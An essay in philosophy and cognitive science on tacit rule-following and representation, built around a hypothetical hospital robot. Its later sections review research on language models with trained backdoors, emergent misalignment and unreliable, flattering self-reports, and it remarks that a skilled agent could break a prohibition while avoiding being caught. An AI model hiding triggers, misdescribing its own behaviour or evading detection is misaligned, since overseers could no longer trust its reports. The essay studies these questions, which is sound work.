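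Trevor Robbins and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 1996. They asked weak and strong players to choose moves in chess positions while doing a second task. A task that blocked silent speech made no difference. But players chose worse moves when they worked a keypad, which takes up spatial attention, or produced random letters, which takes up general attention. Strong players' moves got worse by as much as weak players' did. If the strong players had been relying only on trained responses, the second task should have affected them less. The players had time to think, though, so the result doesn't show what happens at five seconds a move.

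In 2004, Bruce Burns analysed results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. This supports the Dreyfus brothers, because players who have little time to search through possible moves must rely mostly on recognizing positions. But the correlation concerns who beats whom, so it would be just as high if everyone played much worse in blitz.

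In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find the blunders that the same 23 grandmasters made in slow games and in faster "rapid" ones. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in the rapid games, and larger ones. Quick recognition seems to explain most of the difference between a strong player and a weak one, while slower thinking seems to catch some of the strong player's worst mistakes. An agent's worst mistakes matter more than its average move if it must never cross a boundary.

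### Attention and hard cases

If experts no longer need to supervise their movements, making them do so might harm their performance. Sian Beilock and colleagues tested this in 2002. Experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a particular tone than while attending to their swing. The researchers also had soccer players dribble a ball through a slalom course while either listening for a target word or keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their stronger right foot did better when they listened for the word. With their left foot they did better when they attended to the foot, and so did novices with either foot.

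The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, doubts that such experiments show that thinking harms experts. Soccer players don't normally monitor which side of the foot is touching the ball, so the instruction may have hurt their performance by drawing their attention to something useless. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts often plan, monitor and deliberate while they perform at their best. The psychologist Fernand Gobet similarly thinks that chess masters recognize familiar patterns and use them to guide a search through possible moves. In 2016, Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed that automatic processes control most of the details of a movement, while the expert keeps conscious control of strategy and the wider situation, and needs more of this control as the task gets harder.

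Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, reply that these critics caricature the brothers' view. The brothers had claimed only that experts don't solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". In a new enough situation, an expert falls back on rules and maxims, much as a beginner would. Experts may also stop to question their first impression when the stakes are high and they have time. But Rousse and Dreyfus deny that every change of strategy needs conscious control. A baseball outfielder who sees that he can't reach a ball may switch at once to playing it off the wall, without deciding to.

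The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Both accept that experts often act without deliberating in easy, familiar cases and that they deliberate in some hard ones. They still disagree about how much experts deliberate in the cases in between. Robbins's experiment somewhat supports the critics, but the outfielder's quick switch may well work as Rousse and Dreyfus describe.

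### Knowing how and knowing that

Besides the regress argument, Ryle had another reason to deny that an expert's know-how consists of propositions. He thought that people exercise know-how in what they do, and he compared rules to spectacles, which we look through but not at. Someone who keeps appealing to principles doesn't know how to act, just as someone who keeps looking at his spectacles is having trouble seeing through them. Ryle thought that skilled people do have standards, which show in the way they perform.

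In *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their example of Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. On their analysis, Hannah knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it in a practical manner.

The last condition is meant to answer an objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, a swimming teacher may point to a swimmer and tell a beginner, "You could swim that way too." The beginner now knows a proposition about how to swim, but she would still sink. Stanley and Williamson can answer that she doesn't yet think of this way of swimming practically. Critics find the idea obscure, and some suspect that it is just know-how under another name. Glick's *Practical modes of presentation*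 (2015) argues that it cannot solve the problem.

Carlotta Pavese tries to make the idea more precise by comparing practical thinking to a computer program, which divides a task into steps the machine can already carry out. On her account, Hannah represents cycling practically if she represents it through instructions she can execute. This answers the objection about the swimmer, but it requires much less than most people expect of knowledge. The chess program that brings its queen out early also contains instructions it can execute, but it can't use them as premises in reasoning.

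A similar problem arises with belief. People who catch balls shift their gaze ahead of the ball in quick jumps, although they believe they watch it all the way. A defender of Stanley and Williamson can still credit them with a correct belief about their method by counting as a belief any state that disposes them to act in ways that would succeed if that belief were true. But then their "knowledge" could be the same disposition that Ryle had in mind. Neither position settles whether people store a statement of the rule. Ryle denied that skilled people must consider a proposition before they act, which is compatible with many kinds of internal mechanism, while Stanley and Williamson can attribute knowledge of a proposition to someone who has no sentence stored anywhere. Hubert Dreyfus's claim that the brain contains no representations of the skill goes further than Ryle's and needs evidence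 about the brain.

The patient known as HM seemed to offer such evidence. After surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat epilepsy, he could no longer form new memories of facts, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Some philosophers took this to show that skill is separate from knowledge of facts. Pavese, and also Stanley with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, pointed out that HM needed the instructions again before every trial, because he kept his skill at tracing but did not remember the task. The ward robot could have a similar gap if its arm had learned to stop smoothly at the cabinet door but nothing told it when to stop.

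In a later paper, *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) answer the objection that no stored fact could prepare an expert for new situations. They define skill as a disposition to gain, at the moment of acting, the knowledge that the action needs. A skilled basketball player knows that this defender is likely to fall for a feint now, and a minute later she may know that another is not. If they are right, a robot skilled at keeping to the prohibition would know at each door whether to leave it shut. It would represent where the boundary lies one case at a time, without any general rule.

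### Virtue without a code

Dougherty argues in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that Ryle's interest in know-how was partly ethical and went back to the old question of whether virtue is a kind of knowledge. Ryle denied that a good person must have implicit knowledge of the rules of right conduct. The philosopher John McDowell developed a similar view in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, and that nobody could turn this sensitivity into a set of rules. However carefully someone drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, even if she had not changed her mind about kindness, because no formula could capture her view of it.

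McDowell used the case of Wittgenstein's pupil to answer the objection that a kind person isn't consistently following anything if no rule connects her judgements. The case suggests that no formula guarantees consistency even in arithmetic. If we accept that people can add consistently without such a guarantee, we can't require one for kindness.

McDowell's conclusion depends on what counts as a code. If a network gave the same verdicts as a kind person in every case, its connection strengths would be a finite description of those verdicts. But nobody could read them and apply them as a principle, and McDowell thought that kind of principle was impossible. His argument also doesn't rule out simple prohibitions, such as telling a hospital robot "Never open the medicine cabinet." This rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance when a child needs adrenaline and only the robot is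 near. The hospital may adopt it anyway because it worries more about the robot's judgement than about those rare mistakes.

McDowell also distinguished a virtuous person from one who is merely self-controlled. Suppose two soldiers must cross open ground to reach a wounded friend. The self-controlled soldier weighs the danger against the friend's need and goes because he judges the need greater. The brave soldier sees the danger just as clearly, but on McDowell's view the friend's need "silences" the danger, so that it no longer counts as a reason to stay back.

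This seems right about an honest cashier, who doesn't weigh her reputation against the money in the till, but it is less convincing about the soldier. Aristotle, whom McDowell was following, said that the prospect of death pains a brave man because he has so much to lose. That pain may suggest that he still treats the loss as a reason to act differently. McDowell could reply that a person can regret a loss without treating it as such a reason.

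Silencing, in McDowell's sense, requires an agent to grasp what it is refusing. A soldier who hadn't noticed the danger would not be silencing anything, and to see what the situation requires, he has to understand that his friend will probably die without help. He needs some grasp of the act and of what depends on it, but he doesn't need a general rule.

A machine could produce the same pattern of behaviour with much less. The robot described earlier reached past a red cross because several small pressures together outweighed it. Its builders could add a switch that sets every such pressure to zero whenever the camera detects a cross. The arm would then stay back however many pressures there were, and the robot wouldn't have to represent medicines or patients. But the switch doesn't help the robot recognize the cabinet, so if the hospital paints over the cross, the switch stays off and nothing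 counts against reaching.

### Skill and rare cases

Virtue also differs from skill. Stanley and Williamson, following Aristotle, note that people can show a skill by failing on purpose. For example, only a very good player can lose deliberately without anyone noticing. But nobody shows generosity by choosing to give nothing to a person in need. An agent that is skilled at following a prohibition may therefore still violate it, and could use the same skill to avoid being caught.

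People also judge skill mainly by success in ordinary cases. Suppose the robot passes the medicine cabinet 73,000 times a year, and ten of those passes are unusual. If it handles every ordinary pass correctly but opens the cabinet in five of the unusual ones, its success rate is 99.993 per cent. The hospital would still have five violations, although the same success rate in a chess player would show exceptional skill.

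Experience can even make some unusual cases harder. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave expert chess players problems that had both a familiar solution and a shorter one. The familiar solution kept many of them from finding the shorter one, and they performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. The very strongest players were less affected.

Language models can make a similar mistake. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, report that a model can repeat the standard answer to a problem after a small change has made it nonsensical for the new version, because so much text gives that answer. They expect models to get such examples right once people have written about them. That would correct the known exceptions, but a model must also handle exceptions that nobody has written about yet.

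Rousse and Dreyfus describe such a case from 1949, when a wildfire at Mann Gulch in Montana forced a team of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into wildfires, to run uphill through tall grass. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead and told them to lie down where it had burned. They thought he had gone mad and kept running. Dodge survived in the ashes, and thirteen of the others died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that Dodge held back from his first view of the situation long enough to see the grass differently. Nobody can check what Dodge was thinking, but most of the men who ran died, even though running from the fire would have been the right response on most days.

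Experts sometimes know in advance that their habits will fail them. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of visitors to England from countries that drive on the right. Their trained responses may take them into oncoming traffic, so they must keep reminding themselves of the local rule or read the warnings painted at the edge of the pavement. They can do this because they understand the rule and know they are abroad. A robot that learned only from penalties has no rule to consult, and unless its builders give it some way to detect an unfamiliar ward, it will respond there as it did in the familiar one.

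## Following a rule without being able to state it

A visitor who has read the English rule of the road can recite it. Many people who follow a rule can't state it, but that doesn't show that they have no representation of it. The ward robot's control program might read the sentence "never open the medicine cabinet" before every movement. If the robot had no way to speak, it would represent the rule explicitly but be unable to report it. Another robot might have only a trained reaction to red crosses and a loudspeaker that plays the same sentence whenever someone asks about its rules. This robot would report the rule, though the sentence plays no part in moving its arm.

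Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because they usually find out what someone knows by asking. Since the 1960s, they have looked for cases in which people learn and use a rule but can't say what it is.

### Learning a grammar from strings of letters

In 1967 the American psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorize meaningless strings of letters. He didn't tell them that an artificial grammar, a small set of rules about which letters may follow which, had produced all the strings. A simple grammar of this kind could have three steps:

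1. Write T or V. After T, go to step 2. After V, skip to step 3.
2. Write any number of Ps, or none, and then a T.
3. Write S and stop, or write X and go back to step 2.

This grammar permits TPPTS and VXPTS, but not TPXTS, because X never follows P.

Reber then told the participants that the strings had followed rules, without saying which, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They did better than chance. In experiments like this one, people regularly get 55 to 70 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Yet most of them can say little about why they accepted or rejected a string, and some are convinced they were guessing. Reber called this implicit learning, and argued that people had unconsciously acquired abstract knowledge of the grammar.

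In another study he asked participants to write instructions for newcomers. Newcomers who used the instructions also did better than chance, but not as well as the people who had written them. The writers could evidently state some of what they knew.

### Grammar or fragments

The participants may never have learned the grammar. Someone who remembers only which pairs of letters occurred would also reject TPXTS, because PX looks unfamiliar. The string TXPTS breaks the grammar, since X can't follow an opening T, but each of its pairs (TX, XP, PT and TS) occurs somewhere in the permitted strings. Someone who knows the grammar should therefore reject it, while someone who knows only the pairs should accept it.

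In 1990 the psychologists Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau had some people study only the pairs, and they judged new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Those who had studied whole strings were also much worse at rejecting strings like TXPTS than strings with an unfamiliar pair. People can often report their knowledge of pairs. When Don Dulany and colleagues asked participants in 1984 to mark the letters that made each string right or wrong, the marks predicted their judgements well.

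A participant could also judge new strings without any general knowledge, by accepting those that resemble strings she has memorized. Hahn and Chater call models that work this way "structure mirrors". Similar strings tend to obey the same rules, so her judgements reflect the grammar even though she has no internal statement of it.

Reber's best evidence for abstract knowledge was that people still benefited from their training when he kept the grammar but changed all the letters, so that none of the letter pairs were familiar. But a person needs only to remember TPPTS and compare it with ABBAC to notice that their letters repeat in the same pattern. In 1996 Martin Redington and Nick Chater showed that programs could match the human results by storing only fragments and working out during the test how the new letters corresponded to the old ones. So the participants may have had no general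 rule, conscious or unconscious, until the test led them to look for a pattern.

Patients with amnesia seemed to offer better evidence that the knowledge was unconscious, but their results don't require a separate unconscious system. In 1992 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues found that these patients sorted new strings about as well as other people but were worse at recognizing the strings they had studied. Sorting can succeed with memories too weak for recognition, and Annette Kinder and David Shanks later reproduced the patients' pattern in a network with a single memory system just by making it learn more slowly.

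### When a failure to report counts as evidence

In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John set two criteria for showing that learning is unconscious. Their information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information that produces the behaviour. If participants sort strings by familiar pairs of letters and the experimenter asks for the rules of the grammar, their failure to state the rules doesn't show that they learned unconsciously, because they may have been using the pairs consciously. The sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. An open question such as "How did you decide?" can easily fall short of this, since people leave out what they are unsure of. Shanks and St. John concluded that the existing experiments had not met both criteria and so had not established unconscious learning.

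More recent work has strengthened the second complaint. In one popular experiment, people search a screen for a target and find it faster when the other items are in an arrangement they have seen before, although they seem unable to recognize the repeated arrangements. Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks reviewed 73 studies of this effect in 2016. Most of the individual recognition tests found nothing significant, but many were too small to detect a modest effect. When the reviewers combined the tests, people recognized the arrangements slightly better than chance. This undermines the claim that participants had no conscious knowledge of the arrangements, but it doesn't show that conscious recognition made them faster, because the information criterion applies to that claim too.

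When people do state a rule, they may state it too vaguely. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned from examples which objects counted as "wudsy", an invented word. The rules they reported were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

The robot's builders could make both mistakes. Suppose the robot avoids white doors. If they ask whether it has a rule about medicines, it could truthfully answer "no" whether or not it represents a rule about colour. If they ask only "Do you have any rules?", it may fail to state a rule that it would have picked out from a list.

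### Models that describe their own training

Researchers can control these experiments more tightly with language models. Developers often train models on rules written out in words, but a researcher can also teach a model a new behaviour using only examples, and check that none of the examples names the behaviour.

Jan Betley and colleagues did this in 2025, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one experiment they trained the model to always choose a gamble over a safe option, using examples that didn't describe the choices as risky. They then asked the model about itself without showing it any examples. In one exchange, given in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the model described its predisposition in choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model Betley and colleagues had trained to write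 insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of Betley's experiments with smaller models from Google and Alibaba. In the third, the model plays a game in which it tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying the word first itself. The percentages below are the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

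| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | After a minimal change to one layer | After changes to all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write secure or insecure? | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | What word do you want the user to say? Define it. | 56% | 68% |

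Many of these questions have only two possible answers, so a model could get some right by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because when Bozoukov and colleagues applied the internal change from the gambling task to the coding task, or the reverse, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers were correct.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) set models the harder task of stating a rule or fact that no single training example contains. They gave five real cities code names and trained GPT-3.5 on their distances from known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added errors to the distances. Many places lie at that distance from Sydney, so the model had to combine many examples to work out that City 50337 was Paris. When asked which city a code name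 stood for, it gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. When asked to choose the city's local food from among the dishes of neighbouring countries, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 57 per cent.

In another task they trained the model on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetical functions. One function divided a number by 3 and rounded down, turning 19 into 6. The model could then write correct definitions of most of the simple functions, though it had trouble with those that both multiplied and added. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, which it had not been trained to do with these functions. By Evans's standard, this range of uses makes what the models learned more like a belief than like the rat's aversion to a food.

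Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on outputs from a mixture of two functions, without naming either function. GPT-3.5 learned to produce suitable outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly at picking the two functions from a list, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better on every task the researchers gave both models.

Betley's group found another limit with backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't say what the trigger was. They had some representation of the rule but couldn't report when it applied. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, could not reproduce even the first of these results in Google's Gemma 3. Their model learned to gamble only when the trigger was present and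 got nearly every new case right, but it answered questions about the backdoor less accurately than before the training.

### What the descriptions draw on

A model could correctly call itself risk-seeking without having examined its own habits. Wang and colleagues found that training had often added almost the same set of numbers to a model's internal activity whatever the text was about, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. In a model that they trained to make safe choices, this push favoured words for "reduction" and "caution" in several languages. A push towards the concept of risk could make a model both take a gamble and answer "risky" when asked about itself, which is a simpler explanation than self-examination.

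A single push is a less plausible explanation for detailed reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as "Macbeth" buying a flat. They assigned each character random weights between –100 and +100 for five features, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o on the characters' choices but never on the weights, then asked it how heavily it weighed each feature when choosing for a character. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Without this training, the correlation was only 0.10. After the researchers also trained the model to report the weights of half the characters, its correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. They leave open whether the model was introspecting, but it could not have guessed random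 weights from common sense.

A model's reports about itself can also change when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that each model did this better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. When they changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model harmful in unrelated ways. It then rated itself as more harmful than the original model or a version they had retrained to behave well.

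The results are much weaker for tendencies that models have without such special training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how their behaviour would vary between situations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer in different subjects if a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did slightly better, at 0.28, and the average of other models' self-predictions reached 0.35. The models seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant. Their self-predictions were also flattering, putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

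Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations may not be represented in any of the separate computations that produce a model's words. The model would then have no record of the rate to consult, just as a glass contains no record of how often it would break. This may explain why models do well on a single strong habit, which affects the computation every time, and badly on a pattern that shows only over hundreds of cases.

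In other cases the model has the information but doesn't report it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models hundreds of odd habits, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra connection strengths, that made the models describe these habits. They then attached it to models with habits that the adapter hadn't been trained to report. Without the adapter, models of all sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family described such habits less than 10 per cent of the time. With it, the smallest was right 37.7 per cent of the time and the largest 77.3 per cent.

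The adapter can't have supplied descriptions of habits that weren't in its training, so the information must have been in the models. Even adding one fixed set of numbers to a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. In Shanks and St. John's terms, asking an ordinary question had been an insensitive test. But the adapter also often reported habits from its own training that a model didn't have. A builder who used it on the robot would get reports of more rules, but the robot wouldn't actually follow some of them.

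### A correct method that the model did not use

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 on two parallel paths but explains the sum differently. When researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This method gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do arithmetic by whatever means gave the right answers.

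People do much the same. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a common theory about what usually causes it, so an outsider could have given the same explanation. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with AI agents in general suggests that models do something similar.

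Results on grammar, where the debate about tacit knowledge began, are less clear. Researchers can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences that differ only in one error. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used both methods and found no evidence that a model's answers came from the knowledge behind its probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on null results, which was also the weakness in the studies of unconscious learning. It adds that, if the conclusion is right, a model might judge sentences accurately using something like factual knowledge, such as knowledge of a recipe, but produce them using something else. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also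 separates the ability to judge sentences when asked from an internal distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

A model's correct sums match the schoolbook method whether or not the model uses it, so, as with Quine's schoolboys, comparing the stated rule with the behaviour can't settle whether the rule guides it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models and people on text games with hidden rules and found that those who stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently (the correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people). A good statement is therefore a useful sign that the player has learned something, but some models may have succeeded by recalling earlier examples without working out the rule.

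Suppose a language model controls the ward robot, and the only white cabinet in its training held the medicines. If someone asks the robot what it avoids, it may answer "the medicine cabinet", because that is a sensible rule for a hospital and the model was trained on a lot of text about hospitals. This answer fits everything the robot has done so far. But its arm may still be responding to white doors. If so, the robot will reach into a grey medicine cabinet even while correctly saying that the medicine cabinet is off limits.

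The builders can test for a causal connection in both directions between the robot's behavior and its description of its rule. They could retrain the arm to avoid a different cabinet and see whether the description changes without further training. If it doesn't, the description probably comes from general knowledge. They could also change what the robot says about its rule and see whether the arm's behavior changes. If the arm behaves as before, the statement wasn't guiding it. A description might pass the first test and fail the second, because a model can report a habit accurately without using the report to act.

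### Rules that training leaves unstated

Builders might train the robot by penalties alone to keep its rule tacit. They may think that a robot without a statement of the prohibition can't reason about it, look for exceptions or plan ways around it. This may work for a simple network that only moves an arm, but Treutlein's experiments show that it isn't guaranteed to work for a capable language model, which can piece together information from scattered examples even when no single example contains it. A robot that already knows what hospitals keep in locked cabinets might need only a few penalties to infer both the prohibition and the reason for it.

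The rule may still remain tacit, as the backdoor in Gemma 3 did by every test Wang and colleagues ran. But the robot's failure to report the rule would be poor evidence for this, because most of the Qwen3 models' habits also went unreported until the researchers attached the adapter. Builders could learn more by giving the robot a task in which the rule is useful for something other than controlling its own arm. They might ask it to plan a delivery round for a second robot without this training. If the plan leaves out the medicine cabinet, and a plan from the same model before the penalties included it, the robot can use information about the prohibition in planning, whatever it answers when asked about its rules.

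## Whether turning back at a boundary means representing it

Someone might object that the builders don't need a planning test. On every round, the robot reaches into the linen cupboard and draws back from the medicine cabinet. It couldn't treat the two doors differently unless something inside it was different at each one. That difference looks like a representation of the boundary, even if the robot can't report it or plan with it.

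The reasoning has three steps:

1. An agent that acts on one side of a boundary and refrains on the other must be in different inner states on the two sides.
2. An inner state that tracks a difference in the world and controls what the agent does is a representation of that difference.
3. The agent therefore represents the boundary.

If this discrimination argument is sound, keeping to a boundary always involves representing where it lies.

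### Agents that have nothing to tell apart

The claim about inner states is hard to deny for a robot that stands in front of each door in turn and sends its arm different commands. Leaving chance aside, a machine in the same state with the same input does the same thing. So if the commands differ, the input or the state must differ too.

But an agent can have a perfect record without doing this. Suppose the robot pulls at every handle it meets, and the medicine cabinet is locked. It sends its arm the same command at both doors, and only the lock keeps the cabinet shut. Or suppose all its errands run between the laundry and the linen cupboard, so it never comes within ten metres of the cabinet. Neither robot has to distinguish the doors. Each may still be more reliable than a robot that does, the first as long as the staff lock the cabinet and the second as long as nobody changes its errands.

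A defender of the argument can answer that it doesn't apply to these robots, because they don't refrain from anything. That is fair, but it makes the argument harder to use, because a year without a violation doesn't show that a robot refrained. To find out, someone has to put the robot in front of the unlocked cabinet, give it a reason to reach inside and see whether it does.

Some inner differences are also too trivial to count as representations. Suppose the hospital lays a metal strip in the floor in front of the medicine cabinet, which cuts the power to the arm of any robot standing on it. The arm's motor then has power at the linen cupboard but not at the medicine cabinet. This difference is inside the robot, matches the boundary and controls what the robot does. Yet few people would say that the motor without power represents the medicine cabinet, so a representation seems to require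 something more.

### The steam engine's governor

The best-known dispute about what more representation requires is about the governor, a device that James Watt adapted from windmills to keep a steam engine running at a constant speed. The engine turns a flywheel, which turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

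At any steady speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, given by:

cos θ = g / (l × ω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute, 60° at 60 turns and 69° at 70. The angle tracks the speed and controls the valve, so it represents the speed by the standard of the discrimination argument.

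The philosopher Tim van Gelder denied this in 1995 and offered the governor as a model of how minds might work without representations. Bechtel answers his arguments one by one in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

Van Gelder observed that people usually explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations depend on one without using the word. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that could. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between two things doesn't make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, and says a representation also needs a user. He thinks the governor has one, because the valve mechanism uses the angle of the arms as an indicator of speed.

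Van Gelder then questioned the correlation itself, because the formula holds only at a steady speed. When the speed changes, the arms take time to catch up, and they move the valve in the meantime. Bechtel takes this to show only that the arms misrepresent the speed for a while, and any theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation. Van Gelder's deepest reason was that the arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behaviour, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand for something and also help to change it.

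Tonneau suggests that the two disagree because they have different conceptions of representation, which seems right. Bechtel requires only that one thing stand in for another for some user, and he describes the angle of the arms as a very low-level representation. By that standard, a robot that reacts to red crosses probably represents something too. (Cyberneticists have claimed to prove that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, but Bechtel's case for the arms doesn't depend on this.)

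Even so, the arms stand for how fast the engine is turning, not for how fast it should turn. Van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer that measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with a desired speed and calculates how far to move the valve. It has to store the desired speed. In Watt's governor, the desired speed depends on the dimensions of the arms and the linkage, and no part indicates it to any other part, so in Cummins's terms the governor embodies the desired speed without representing it.

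A boundary can work in the same way. Suppose a sensor measures the distance between the robot's hand and the cabinet, and the arm's motor weakens as that distance shrinks, so the hand always stops 30 centimetres short. The robot would represent the distance, in Bechtel's sense, but nothing in it would stand for the line at 30 centimetres.

### What a detector has to do

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, thinks that standards like Bechtel's are too low. He asks us to imagine an explanation of some mental ability that involves no representations. It would still have to describe a mechanism whose parts go into particular states in response to particular inputs. If responding to an input were enough for representing it, this explanation would involve representations after all. Ramsey complains that "representation" has come to mean little more than an inner state that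 causes something. He argues that anyone who calls a state a representation should explain how it does the job of one in the system that contains it. He calls this the job description challenge.

His criticism applies especially to receptors, which are states that a particular condition regularly sets off. *Representation Re-construed* notes that if all receptors counted as representations, the firing pin of a gun would represent whether the trigger is depressed, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. According to Sprevak, Ramsey proposes to call such states causal relays or dispositions instead. If we follow Ramsey, the discrimination argument establishes only the undisputed point that the robot's disposition to draw back has some physical basis.

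*Representation Re-construed* agrees with him that these consequences are absurd, but questions whether cognitive scientists use such a crude notion. A more demanding notion requires a representation to share the structure of what it represents. Morgan argues that this notion doesn't single out minds either, because plants contain such representations too.

Fred Dretske's theory sets an intermediate standard. As Bechtel explains, the height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature because the two reliably vary together. For Dretske, a state that carries information is a representation only if carrying it is the state's function, meaning that another process uses the state for this information and the state is there for that reason. Such a state misrepresents when it occurs without the information it is supposed to carry.

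The dead motor fails this test because no other part of the robot uses it to determine the robot's position. A trained reaction to red crosses may pass, if the penalties in training gave the cross detector the function of guiding the arm.

It is less clear what the detector then represents. Bechtel discusses cells in the frog's retina that fire more when small, blob-like shapes move across their field of view. Researchers call them bug detectors because the frog responds to their firing in the right way to catch bugs. By the same reasoning, the robot's detector might represent medicine cabinets, even though it responds only to crosses. Kripke's sceptic could still propose other candidates.

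That would give the defender of the discrimination argument her conclusion, but it would be little use to the hospital. An agent can represent a boundary in this sense and still be very bad at keeping to it. The frog's cells also fire at small moving shapes that aren't bugs, and the robot's detector also responds to a first-aid box. On Millikan's view, as Bechtel reports it, a radiation alarm that had only ever given false alarms would still represent radiation leaks, because its designers made it to detect them.

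### Drawing back and keeping out

These theories are mostly about states that carry information about the world, whereas a prohibition is about what to do. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation. She starts from the view, shared by many philosophers including Nicholas Shea, that calling a state a representation should help explain something.

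When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. Ordinary cause and effect explains this completely, so Ward calls the firing a trigger. By contrast, a state in the premotor cortex can make a monkey grasp an object with different fingers and from different starting positions. Saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain how the monkey gets the same result by different movements. On Ward's account, a state of this kind is a representation only if it could bring about its outcome through different behaviours.

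Ward also requires the state to contribute specifically to that outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because she needs balance for many other actions too. Similarly, a flat battery keeps the robot out of the medicine cabinet, but its contribution isn't specific to the cabinet, because it keeps the robot out of every other cupboard too.

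By this standard, a mechanism that can only pull the arm back is a trigger. It would be a representation if it could also lead the robot to take another route, turn down an errand or ask a nurse to fetch the drugs, depending on the situation. An observer can't tell the two apart by watching the arm draw back at the door, because both produce that movement. The discrimination argument therefore doesn't remove the need for other tests.

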